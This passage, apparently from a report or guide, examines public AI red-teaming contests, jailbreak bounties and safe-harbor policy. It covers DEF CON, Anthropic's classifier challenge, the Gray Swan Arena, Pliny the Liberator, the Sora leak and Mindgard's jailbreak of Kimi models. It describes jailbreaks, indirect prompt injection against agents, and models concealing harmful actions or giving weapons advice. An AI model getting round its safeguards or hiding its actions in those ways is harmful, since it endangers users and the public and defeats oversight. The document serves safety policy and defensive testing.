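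The organiser must also define what counts as a valid finding. In the Arena, the model itself has to produce most of the harmful content, so an entrant can't paste in forbidden text and have the model repeat it. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* rules also exclude parody. Anthropic's bounty is for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the question. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a later DEF CON contest whose organisers asked for flaws missing from the model's published description. That definition rewards entrants for testing a developer's claims rather than hunting for rude outputs.

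Judging thousands of entries by hand would take too long. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gray Swan used two automated judges for an Arena contest in late 2025. One checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. The other scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid what had happened, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. In the spring contest, entrants who disagreed with an automated verdict could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes.

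Organisers then remove duplicates. In the spring contest, a success counted once per person, model and target behaviour. In the later contest, Gray Swan compared digital fingerprints of the attacks and deleted identical texts aimed at the same model and behaviour. Moving a comma changes the fingerprint, so this method misses reworded copies. Engineers still have to group the attacks by underlying weakness, because one fix may stop hundreds of them.

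Payment may come with conditions. The spring contest paid only people who had earned at least $100, and smaller sums carried over to future contests. Winners were responsible for their own taxes.

The last step is to hand the results to engineers. After the late-2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on openly available models, and gave the British and American institutes the full data. A developer should schedule engineers' time for repairs before it announces a prize.

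### Three designs in figures

The table's figures for the DEF CON event come from the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, and those for Anthropic's public challenge come from HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the spring 2025 Arena contest, and Dziemian and colleagues cover the later one. A dash means the organisers gave no separate count.

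| | DEF CON, August 2023 | Anthropic, February 2025 | Arena, spring 2025 | Arena, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 339 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Conversations or attempts | 17,469 | More than 300,000 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Submissions for judging | 6,384 | — | — | 67,634 |
| Valid findings | 2,702 | Four teams passed every level | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | Three graphics cards, worth $13,500 in all | $55,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
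| Prizes per participant | About $6 | About $162 | About $86 | About $86 |

The contests' success rates can't be compared because their units differ too much. A DEF CON conversation averaged more than nine messages, while an attempt in the late-2025 contest was a single exchange. The findings also differ in value, since DEF CON accepted a wrong sum as a success, while Anthropic's challenge accepted a way past every one of the company's filters.

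### DEF CON in 2023

AI Village, which runs the AI programme at DEF CON, organised the event with two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The White House supported it, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public event of its kind. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, supplied models. About 2,500 people queued before the doors opened on the first day, and SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

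Each contestant had 50 minutes and a board of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. That left less than two and a half minutes per task, so people had to choose which ones to try. Seven judges scored the entries and accepted 42 percent by the organisers' counts, although the slides give 45 percent. The three people with the most points each won a graphics card.

Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, the lead coordinator, told TRT World beforehand that the event would be "a direct pipeline to give feedback to companies". But the organisers did not publish their main report until 2024, by which time companies had released newer models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's summary, which concludes that ordinary users can get biased or false answers from a model by accident. The data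 couldn't show which company's product was safer, because the organisers had not labelled the conversations by developer, and some companies had supplied bare research models while others had added safety filters.

This was a modest amount of repair for the time more than 2,000 people spent. But the organisers also wanted people outside the AI companies to help judge the models. Singh and colleagues consider this involvement a purpose of public red teaming in its own right, because it teaches people how these systems fail and helps communities get their concerns heard.

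### Anthropic's paid challenge

Anthropic invited people to try to defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a first round, 183 people spent up to two months attacking a prototype for a prize of up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, The Decoder reported.

The public round ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each with a question the model was supposed to refuse. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight by any mixture of methods, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a single method. One team passed every level with a single method, another came close to doing so, and two more passed every level with several methods. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000, $25,000 more than the two advertised prizes combined.

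The public found in eight days what the invited testers had missed in two months. Having more participants may partly explain this, but the system and the questions had also changed between the rounds, so the results don't fairly compare the two groups. The result still gave Anthropic a clear answer about its defence, because Anthropic had asked a narrow question.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by that narrowness. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the forbidden questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. His criticism is strong because someone planning an attack might need only one answer. Anthropic could have kept the top prize for a universal method and paid less for partial ones.

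Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version, as *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced, and its standing programme now accepts reports at any time. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimated the cost of reliably breaking four leading models. For the two strongest, it found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000, so a bounty of a few thousand dollars would be unlikely to cover the cost of breaking either one.

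### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan runs contests as part of a continuing business. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded the company in 2023 and opened the Arena in September 2024. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, according to Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers*. Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs its safety committee, which oversees major launches. That tie is relevant to whether Gray Swan's tests of OpenAI's models can be considered independent.

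Kahn puts the Arena's membership at about 15,000, based on participation in its Discord channel. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) claimed more than 23,000. Neither figure shows how many people do the testing. The 464 entrants in the late-2025 contest equal about 3 percent of 15,000, and Dziemian and colleagues think a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

Entrants broke every model in both contests. In the later one, success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants could switch between models, so the comparison is less controlled than a laboratory test, but most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. Staff of several sponsoring developers helped write the paper, which is another reason to be careful with the ranking.

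On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the $300,000 in prizes. New scenarios were due each week until 2 November. Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, describes the targets in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) as the kind of agent software that companies already run, and calls the contest the most realistic so far.

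Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan has had to work to keep its members interested. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and paid assignments for people who do well. Gray Swan also runs private arenas, sometimes with models that have no safeguards, for vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. The public contests therefore help it recruit for work it could not open to everyone.

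### How payment shapes the search

A prize for the first success favours speed. The spring 2025 contest gave $300 to the first person to make a given model fail on all of a week's targets. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, breaks ties partly by who finished earlier. Someone who suspects a rival is hours ahead has good reason to give up, and the winner earns nothing extra by studying why the attack worked. The developer quickly learns whether anyone can break the system, but not how many other ways there are to do it.

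Paying per finding encourages entrants to look for easy flaws. The spring contest divided $45,000 of its prizes equally among successes. In an example from its rules, 3,000 successes share a $15,000 pool, so each is worth $5. At that rate, an entrant would earn $30 an hour from easy successes that take ten minutes each, but $1 an hour from a hard one that takes five hours. Counting each success once per model and behaviour stops people from repeating themselves, but a sensible entrant then moves to the next easiest target.

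Gray Swan tried to offset these effects by mixing rewards. It set aside $86,000 for the people who broke the most targets, $25,800 for first successes, $10,000 for examples of models refusing harmless requests and $5,000 for newcomers. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) describes a contest that paid only the top four teams, from $4,000 down to $1,000. Paying by rank gives strong teams a reason to keep working on hard levels, but teams that expect to finish below fourth have little financial reason to enter.

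Bounties for diffuse harms such as bias are harder to price. At DEF CON the most popular task, making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350 conversations. Only 191 were about "overcorrection", in which entrants had to show that a model answered similar questions differently for a majority and a minority group. Conversations are a rough measure of interest, because one person could restart a difficult task many times. A judge can check whether a card number is correct, but an overcorrection entry requires a comparison and a judge who agrees that the difference is unfair.

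Bounties are poorly suited to finding bias that shows up only across many conversations. Suppose an AI agent grants 80 percent of refund requests from one group of customers and 70 percent from another with equally good claims. At the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), a tester would need about 290 conversations per group to detect the gap, and few people would hold nearly 600 conversations for a $5 bounty.

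It makes more sense to pay for such tests by the hour, or to design a contest around people who can recognise the harm. In the second round of a Google-backed contest on image generators, the organisers worked with communities in sub-Saharan Africa to find problems that standard tests may overlook (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024, *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*).

The bank with the refund agent could therefore run a contest for one part of its test. It would build a copy of the agent with invented customers and pay entrants for any refund they got the copy to make that it should not have made. Checking 1,000 submissions at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, slightly more than the 160 the bank had planned for all its security testing. A program that checks whether the copy paid out would save most of that time. The bank should pay its native speakers and debt advisers by the hour to test for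 problems with tone, distress and unfair treatment, rather than include these in the contest.

### What contestants earn

Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, competed in more than 1,000 Arena challenges over almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge. Forbes remarks that this isn't much for a well-paid software engineer. He started for fun because he wasn't a big supporter of AI and liked watching models fail, but he later came to see the work as important.

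Bettridge's hourly rate depends on how long each challenge took, which Forbes doesn't report. At six minutes each, he would have earned $100 an hour, the same as most of the GPT-4 experts in the Financial Times report. At half an hour each, he would have earned $20 an hour, the same as the freelancers Anthropic hired through Upwork for its 2022 study. To match an engineer who earns $150,000 a year (an illustrative figure) for 1,900 hours of work, or about $79 an hour, he would have had to finish each challenge in under eight minutes.

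A salary or an hourly contract also covers the days when a tester finds nothing, and an employer can help staff who are affected by disturbing material. Contestants bear those risks themselves. Bettridge probably did better than most contestants. The spring 2025 contest averaged $86 per person, below the $100 minimum for a payment, so many entrants can't have received any money straight away.

Contests are a cheap way to get a large number of attack attempts. The $171,800 in prizes comes to less than $3 for each successful attack, before the cost of the platform, judges and staff. At $100 an hour, the same money would buy 1,718 hours from contractors, who would have to make more than 1,000 attempts an hour to match the crowd. But a developer that needs someone to study its database for a week, or to return after each repair, still has to hire that person.

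### Cheap labour and training data

These figures support the objection that contests are a way to get skilled labour and otherwise expensive data at a discount. Anyone who enters the Arena grants Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share the submission for any purpose. Forbes reports that the company uses Arena data to train two products it sells: Shade, which attacks clients' systems automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks harmful requests and replies. Forbes also reports that Gray Swan raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million.

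The company has described this use of data in different ways. In the rules for its spring 2025 contest, it told entrants that it "doesn’t train our defenses on your attacks". Gray Swan now advertises Cygnal as trained on attacks that reliably work against the latest models. Both statements could be true if Gray Swan trained Cygnal on other attacks or changed its policy after the contest, but a contestant who relied on the first statement would want to know which explanation is right.

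Gray Swan replies that contestants get more than prize money. It promises that those who take part in *Proving Ground*, its weekly series of practice challenges, will build a public record of skill that can lead to well-paid security work. The ten people with the most successes in the spring contest could also get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The company can also point to a public benefit. It has published its testing software and some of the attacks from the late-2025 contest, and in December 2026 it opened a public tracker of model safety that draws on its contestants' findings. It says it pays for those public evaluations itself and controls the results.

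This reply is most convincing for beginners with no degree or contacts in the field, who may find it hard to get noticed any other way. It is weaker for everyone else. With ten interviews for almost 2,000 entrants, the chance of getting one is about one in 200, and Gray Swan lists its weekly practice series as having no prize money. People may reasonably give their time for fun or for safety research, but they should know whether a company will also build a product from their work. Testers who dislike the terms can decline to take part, and some do.

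An organiser could meet much of the objection at little cost. It could state before entry which products the submissions may be used to train, and ask for separate permission if that changes. It could publish the median payment as well as the prize pool, so that entrants can judge their likely reward. It could also pay a fixed minimum for every accepted finding that a developer uses in a repair. If 500 findings in the spring contest had led to repairs, a minimum of $100 each would have added at most $50,000 to the $171,800 in prizes.

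## Dealing with hacktivists and others who test without an agreement

Someone who dislikes a contest's terms can still open an account and attack the product without permission. The developer can ignore the tester, ban them, accept their report, reward them or recruit them, or combine several of these responses. The right choice depends much more on what the tester did and what they want than on whether they call themselves a researcher or a hacktivist.

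### Five ways to respond

A developer can reasonably ignore an uninvited tester who posts a screenshot of its chatbot swearing, because the developer probably already knows that its model can do this. But a developer that ignores everyone will eventually miss serious reports, and a tester who gets no answer has little reason to keep a flaw private.

A ban is the right response to someone who is stealing data or harming other users, but it doesn't fix the flaw, which other people can still exploit. The banned person may come back under a new email address or publish the method in anger, and the developer loses its best chance of learning how the attack worked.

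Receiving reports takes more effort, because the developer has to publish an address, read what arrives and reply. Suppose the bank with the refund agent gets 200 reports a year, each takes half an hour to check, and one in 20 describes a real flaw. The bank would spend 100 hours to learn of ten flaws. At $100 an hour, each flaw would cost $1,000 to learn about, which is cheap if even one of the ten would have let strangers take money repeatedly. These figures are invented, but a developer can substitute its own.

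Rewards give people a reason to report privately, and they are fairer to testers who have done work the developer would otherwise have paid for. They also attract weak reports from people hoping to get lucky. A published payment scale helps prevent testers from demanding more money by threatening to go public.

When a company recruits a tester, it gains their skill and a contractual promise of discretion. Microsoft did this after hackers had spent years attacking Windows. But the public may lose a critic who was free to speak, and some testers will refuse to join for that reason.

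A sensible policy for most developers is to read every report, pay for valid ones if they can afford to, and offer work to the few people who keep finding serious flaws. Developers should ban only people who cause harm.

### Where good faith ends

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) quotes the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research. Under this definition, the tester must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

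Suppose a customer discovers that the bank's agent will refund an order that never existed. Claiming one small refund on their own account, returning the money and telling the bank would probably fit the definition. Keeping the money, or trying the trick on another customer's account without that customer's consent, would not fit it. If a flaw exposes someone else's data by accident, the rules that Longpre and colleagues propose require the tester to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

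Testers of AI agents can easily cross this line because an agent may have tools that reach the internet. Someone who gets an agent to run their code has already shown the flaw. If they then use that code to explore another company's network, they are breaking into it, whatever they hoped to learn.

Extortion also falls outside good faith, according to HackerOne's guidance for companies and researchers. A tester may ask whether the developer pays for reports but may not offer silence in return for money.

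Publication is harder to judge. Under coordinated disclosure, the tester reports a flaw privately and publishes after the developer has had time to fix it, usually 90 days. Anyone who publishes a working attack before then gives it to people who would misuse it. Warning that a flaw exists without revealing the method does much less damage, and may be the only way to get a company that has not responded to act.

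AI models don't fit this timetable well, because developers often can't repair a jailbreak completely. A tester who had to wait for a complete repair might never publish, so a fixed publication date works better, with an extension if the developer is making progress. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a neutral body at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about a problem that no single company could have fixed.

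The developer may not agree that there is a flaw. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (July 2026) described a jailbreak of SpaceXAI's model that had still worked the weekend before. SpaceXAI warns in its terms of service that suggestive or coarse language may lead to replies involving sexual situations or violence, so the company could argue that the model was behaving as described. A developer can prevent some of these disputes by publishing a list of the outputs it will treat as flaws.

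### Pliny the Liberator and BT6

OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. Four hours later Pliny the Liberator, then using the name Pliny the Prompter, posted a jailbreak for it on X. VentureBeat reported that anyone could paste the text into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it. This was the opposite of coordinated disclosure, because the attack was public before OpenAI had time to respond.

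Pliny told VentureBeat that month that the motives were partly personal, including an intense dislike of being told no and the satisfaction of beating researchers with far more resources. But Pliny also wanted people to see that content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors", and argued that jailbreaks unlock useful things such as songs and financial analysis. AI companies had warned Pliny but never banned the account's owner, who was also doing some red teaming under contract.

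Pliny now helps lead BT6, a collective of 28 hackers who describe themselves as white hats. In *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview, Pliny and a colleague, John V, explained that they also test the tools and software around a model. They want to share their data openly, even when this conflicts with a company's commercial interests. Pliny described jailbreaking as a matter of free speech and freedom of information, and argued that guardrails don't make the world safer because a practised attacker who meets one will "just switch models". Pliny and John V would prefer developers to secure the surrounding system, for instance against data leaks, instead of training the model to refuse.

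The argument about switching is convincing when many models will give the same answer, but weaker when only a few leading models can give serious help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* justifies the company's filters on this ground. Anthropic wants to release models that may pass its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear danger, and it can do so only if people can't easily get round the safeguards. A filter can also stop a novice even if it doesn't stop an expert. FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that guardrails make attacks more expensive, though a determined group could still pay.

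Pliny took part in Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak challenge before objecting to its terms, so Latent Space is only partly right to introduce Pliny as having turned it down. Pliny recalled starting with a modified version of an old jailbreak and getting through about four of the eight levels before a fault appeared in the interface. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, the fault let Pliny and others advance without breaking the model. Pliny then called for Anthropic to release the data it was collecting from contestants. Pliny mainly rejected an arrangement in which volunteers supply attacks and the company keeps them.

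Anthropic had reason to be careful, because the challenge was about chemical weapons and the successful attacks might have helped someone else. But it could have released some of the data, as Gray Swan later did with data from its own contest.

A ban would be nearly useless against someone like Pliny, who has a large following and can use other people's accounts. A contract might work if it gave BT6 early access and let the group publish its methods after a short delay, with any dangerous answers removed. This would meet the demand for open data, and the developer would learn of flaws before everyone else, though it would not settle whether models should have restrictions. A company that insists on permanent secrecy should expect testers like these to refuse the contract and carry on in public.

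### The Sora protest

The artists who protested against OpenAI in November 2024 were among several hundred it had invited to try Sora, its video generator, before release and comment on it. On 26 November some of them put a tool on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that let anyone make videos using their access. In an accompanying open letter, they objected that a company worth about $150 billion was getting bug testing and publicity from artists for nothing, and that OpenAI had to approve each video before an artist could share it. They did not oppose AI as a tool for art. About three hours later OpenAI suspended the early access and replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback.

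The leak was hacktivism in the broad sense, but it was not security research because it revealed no flaw in the model. It also broke the artists' terms of access, so a policy protecting good-faith testers would not have covered it. Artists uninvolved in the protest also lost their access.

Still, the complaint about pay was reasonable. OpenAI's reply would be a good answer to a charge of forcing artists to work, but nobody had made that charge. Paying 300 artists for ten hours each, at the GPT-4 experts' usual $100 an hour, would have cost $300,000. The approval rule probably did as much harm as the lack of pay, because artists could easily take it to mean that OpenAI wanted praise more than criticism.

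This shows that inviting someone to test a product doesn't guarantee their loyalty. Testers who are paid, have someone to complain to and are allowed to criticise the product have less reason to protest by leaking it. Giving each tester separate credentials would also let the developer revoke one person's access without shutting out the rest.

### Mindgard and Moonshot

In July 2026 Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, got past the safeguards of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The models then gave advice on biological weapons and assassinations. The news site bdnews24 retold the BBC's account of what followed in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later, and published its findings in a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard says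 Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month.

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was reviewing the matter internally and was in discussion with Mindgard. It also wrote to Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. That may be accurate, but it doesn't refute the report, because a model can refuse nearly every straightforward request and still comply when someone uses the right method.

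The findings have limits too. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* points out that Mindgard did not establish whether the advice on weapons or assassinations would work. Mindgard said only that it believed hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code and launch attacks over the internet. It also benefits from publicity, because it sells the kind of test that found the problem. None of this excuses Moonshot's apparent silence, since a developer has to read a report before it can judge the findings.

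Mindgard published 47 days after its first email, about half the usual 90 days. If Moonshot really had not replied, Mindgard had little reason to wait longer, provided its post did not give readers a working attack. Kimi is an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. Moonshot can repair the version it hosts, but it can't recall the copies that others already have. Publishing the exact method may therefore do lasting harm, while people who run their own copies can learn from a general warning that they need extra protection.

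A Moonshot employee could have prevented most of this with a short reply in July that named a contact and a date for the next update. The company could then have spent September fixing the flaw instead of answering reporters. A developer's cheapest safeguard is an inbox that someone checks every working day, with a rule for passing on any report that mentions weapons, other people's data or code running outside the system.

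### What the law allows

A developer's terms of service usually forbid the tests an uninvited tester wants to run. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. Anyone who breaks these terms risks losing their account and, at worst, being sued.

Testers in the United States also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Breaking the act can also be a crime. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that a police officer had not exceeded his access when he searched a database he was entitled to use, even though he did it for money. By analogy, testers have a fair defence if they type a forbidden request into their own chatbot account,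 but not if they use the chatbot to open another customer's files. But the case did not involve AI, and Longpre and colleagues describe the law on attacks against models as complicated.

When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking. A student who found a jailbreak probably couldn't afford to contest such a claim the way a newspaper can.

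Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy for federal prosecutors, "good-faith security research should not be charged". This protection is useful but narrow. It does not stop a company from suing or bind state prosecutors or other countries, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also concerns security, so a person testing whether a model treats job applicants fairly may fall outside it. A jailbreaker who wants to abolish filters might struggle to show that the work mainly promotes safety, although Pliny would reply that exposing weak guardrails makes models safer.

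Copyright law adds another risk, because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2023 a petition sought an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who rules on exemptions every three years, refused the exemption in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office recognised the value of the research but concluded that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, which came from developers' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201.

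The refusal suggests that much ordinary jailbreaking may not violate section 1201, so it was less of a defeat than it seems. However, it was not a ruling that jailbreaking is lawful, and developers can still close accounts. Only the developers or new legislation can change that.

Some tests remain risky even if a developer promises not to sue, because that promise doesn't protect testers from criminal prosecution. In some countries, for example, it is a crime to produce certain kinds of images, even to check whether a model will make them.

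### Longpre and colleagues' review of seven developers

Longpre and colleagues compared the early 2024 policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing their rules, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, so Anthropic users who lost an account could expect neither.

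Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers most often. One was Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that the generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly closed his accounts without warning or refund, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to make it harder for him to return. In its terms, the company warned "we're going to come find You" to anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money by doing so.

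Four of the companies, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, already had bug bounties or some form of safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. But these promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone into another person's account, and not jailbreaks or hateful output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so a tester who followed every rule could still lose protection if the results embarrassed the company.

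The review found effects on the research itself. Testers favoured Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own machines without risking the loss of an account. Some chose milder attacks than a real adversary would use, and others shared findings only with friends. Getting into an official access programme seemed to depend partly on knowing someone at the company.

Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. The researchers withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved, and Southen co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with their research, so their evidence leaves out anyone the rules had scared away. The comparison of written policies is more reliable because anyone could check it at the time, but developers have since changed their policies.

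The paper proposes two commitments for developers. The first is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue anyone who follows the company's disclosure rules. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the test. If someone else sued the tester, the company would say publicly that the work had been done in good faith.

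A technical safe harbor would protect the tester's account. The company would set up an access programme with independent review, handle appeals openly and restore accounts it had wrongly closed. It could also let universities or non-profits approve researchers and give each organisation its own access key, so that the organisation would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan acted as this kind of intermediary for researchers who wanted Meta's social-media data.

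After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. This shows that at least one large developer considered part of the proposal workable, although Longpre and colleagues thought the limits of the new wording were still unclear.

### HackerOne's standard promise

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. HackerOne specifies that the text covers attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which many older promises left out.

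The accompanying guidance addresses the complaint about Meta and Anthropic's sole discretion. Under the guidance, a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and if the two disagree, both should look to common practice in security research. The company also may not retroactively withdraw protection from work that was covered. These rules matter most after a damaging discovery, when a company is most tempted to reinterpret its promise.

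HackerOne has been less clear about who has adopted its AI safe harbor. Its launch announcement lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs, Uber and the US Department of Defense as customers, but does not say whether any of them have adopted it. Its guidance names the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the United States Postal Service only as examples of organisations with a safe harbor in general. Companies new to HackerOne get its older safe harbor for conventional software automatically, but must opt in to the AI version. Because a HackerOne customer may not offer the AI protection, a tester should check for the AI badge on the company's HackerOne page.

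The promise also covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. If the bank built its refund agent on another company's model, it could authorise attacks on the agent but could not waive the model developer's terms. A tester who followed the bank's rules might still lose their account with that developer. Before inviting reports, the bank should get the developer's written consent or give testers a copy of the agent that runs under the bank's account.

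HackerOne's announcement is closer to the legal half of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues than to the technical half. It contains no promise of independent review for applications or of an appeal for testers whose accounts are closed by an automated filter.

### Whether a safe harbor shelters misuse

Developers worry that a safe harbor would give criminals an excuse. A fraudster who lost an account could claim to have been doing research, and staff who review suspicious accounts would have to take the claim seriously. Researchers and criminals may send the same messages, since a researcher testing whether a model will help with a biological weapon asks the questions an attacker would ask.

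Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct, which someone could check afterwards. To qualify, a researcher would have to report the flaw promptly, keep it confidential for the agreed period and leave other people's data alone. A fraudster who kept the money and reported nothing wouldn't qualify just by calling it "research". Anything already illegal would remain illegal, and the company would still have a duty to stop misuse.

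This is a good answer to the worry about lawsuits, because a court has time to examine what someone did. It is less convincing about accounts. If a company has to leave an account open while it investigates, a real attacker could get dangerous information in the meantime, and the company couldn't take it back. The researchers accept that the main difficulty is telling attackers from well-meaning testers without much cost. Their suggestion that universities and non-profits approve people in advance would help, but would exclude hobbyists such as Pliny, who have found many of the jailbreaks that developers need to know about.

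A developer could block a dangerous conversation immediately and decide separately whether to penalize the user. It could give the user a reason and a way to appeal to someone outside the enforcement team, who would have to answer within a week. Testers who had reported the flaw, or could show notes made at the time, would get their accounts back. The policy could also require people to stop once they have shown that a safeguard fails, since they seldom need a complete recipe for a weapon to prove it.

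## Setting terms on vetting, access, secrecy and care

A tester whom the developer has hired or invited does not need a safe harbor, because the agreement with the developer already permits the testing. The agreement must also settle how thoroughly the developer will vet the tester, which version of the system the tester will see, who must keep the attacks from outsiders, what the tester may publish, and what help is available if the work proves distressing. Employees need these terms in writing too, since an ordinary employment contract won't specify, for example, who can stop a test outside working hours.

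### What background checks can catch

An identity check confirms that applicants are who they say they are. This matters most for remote testers, whom the developer may never meet. The check can reveal that an applicant was banned under another name or lives in a country under sanctions. A genuine applicant could still hand the login to a friend, so the developer should also give each tester separate credentials and watch for unusual use.

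An employment check shows whether an applicant's claimed experience is real and whether they also work for a competitor. A conflict-of-interest check covers shares, consulting work, research plans and family ties. This check depends largely on what people choose to declare, so it is more likely to find conflicts they forgot about than ones they want to hide. A signed declaration still helps, because a false one gives the developer clear grounds to end the contract.

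None of these checks can predict what a skilled person will do later. In 2025 US federal prosecutors charged two men who worked in security with carrying out ransomware attacks. One was an incident-response manager at the security company Sygnia, and the other was a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint, which helps victims deal with extortionists. Both pleaded guilty that December. According to the Justice Department, they and a third man from the industry used ALPHV BlackCat ransomware against American companies in 2023, and one victim paid them about $1.2 million. Prosecutors did not charge either employer. An employment check would have confirmed that both men held responsible jobs in the field, and most recruiters would have counted that in their favour.

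So a developer should also limit how much damage a dishonest tester could do. It can give access only to the systems the test requires, record what each person does, and make credentials expire when the job ends. These precautions also make it easier to hire someone with a criminal record, as Microsoft's red team has done. Testers with more access should be checked more thoroughly. Someone typing questions into a public chatbot needs little more than an identity check, while a tester given an unreleased model with no safeguards needs all three checks and an interview with someone who knows the field.

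### OpenAI's four levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions of a system that a developer can give to testers. The versions differ mainly in how many safeguards they have, both in the model (its training to refuse certain requests) and in the system around it (filters, monitoring and account bans).

| Version | What the developer gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | An early view of what the model can do, in time to influence its later training | The model is harder to use, may not show its full abilities and needs separate technical support |
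| Unreleased model with some safeguards | A test of refusals and of abilities that later training has added | The results don't describe the safety of the final product |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the system | A test of some of the surrounding filters as well | The test version may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service |
| Public product | A test of everything that a real user would meet | Users already have access when testers find the flaws |

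The right level depends on the question. If a developer wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, safeguards interfere with the test, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could do without them. Testing an early version won't show whether a fraudster could get past the finished product's defences. Findings from an early version may also be out of date by launch, when the model has become more capable or gained new safeguards. A developer that can run only one round should usually test the third version, which is close to the final product but still leaves time for repairs.

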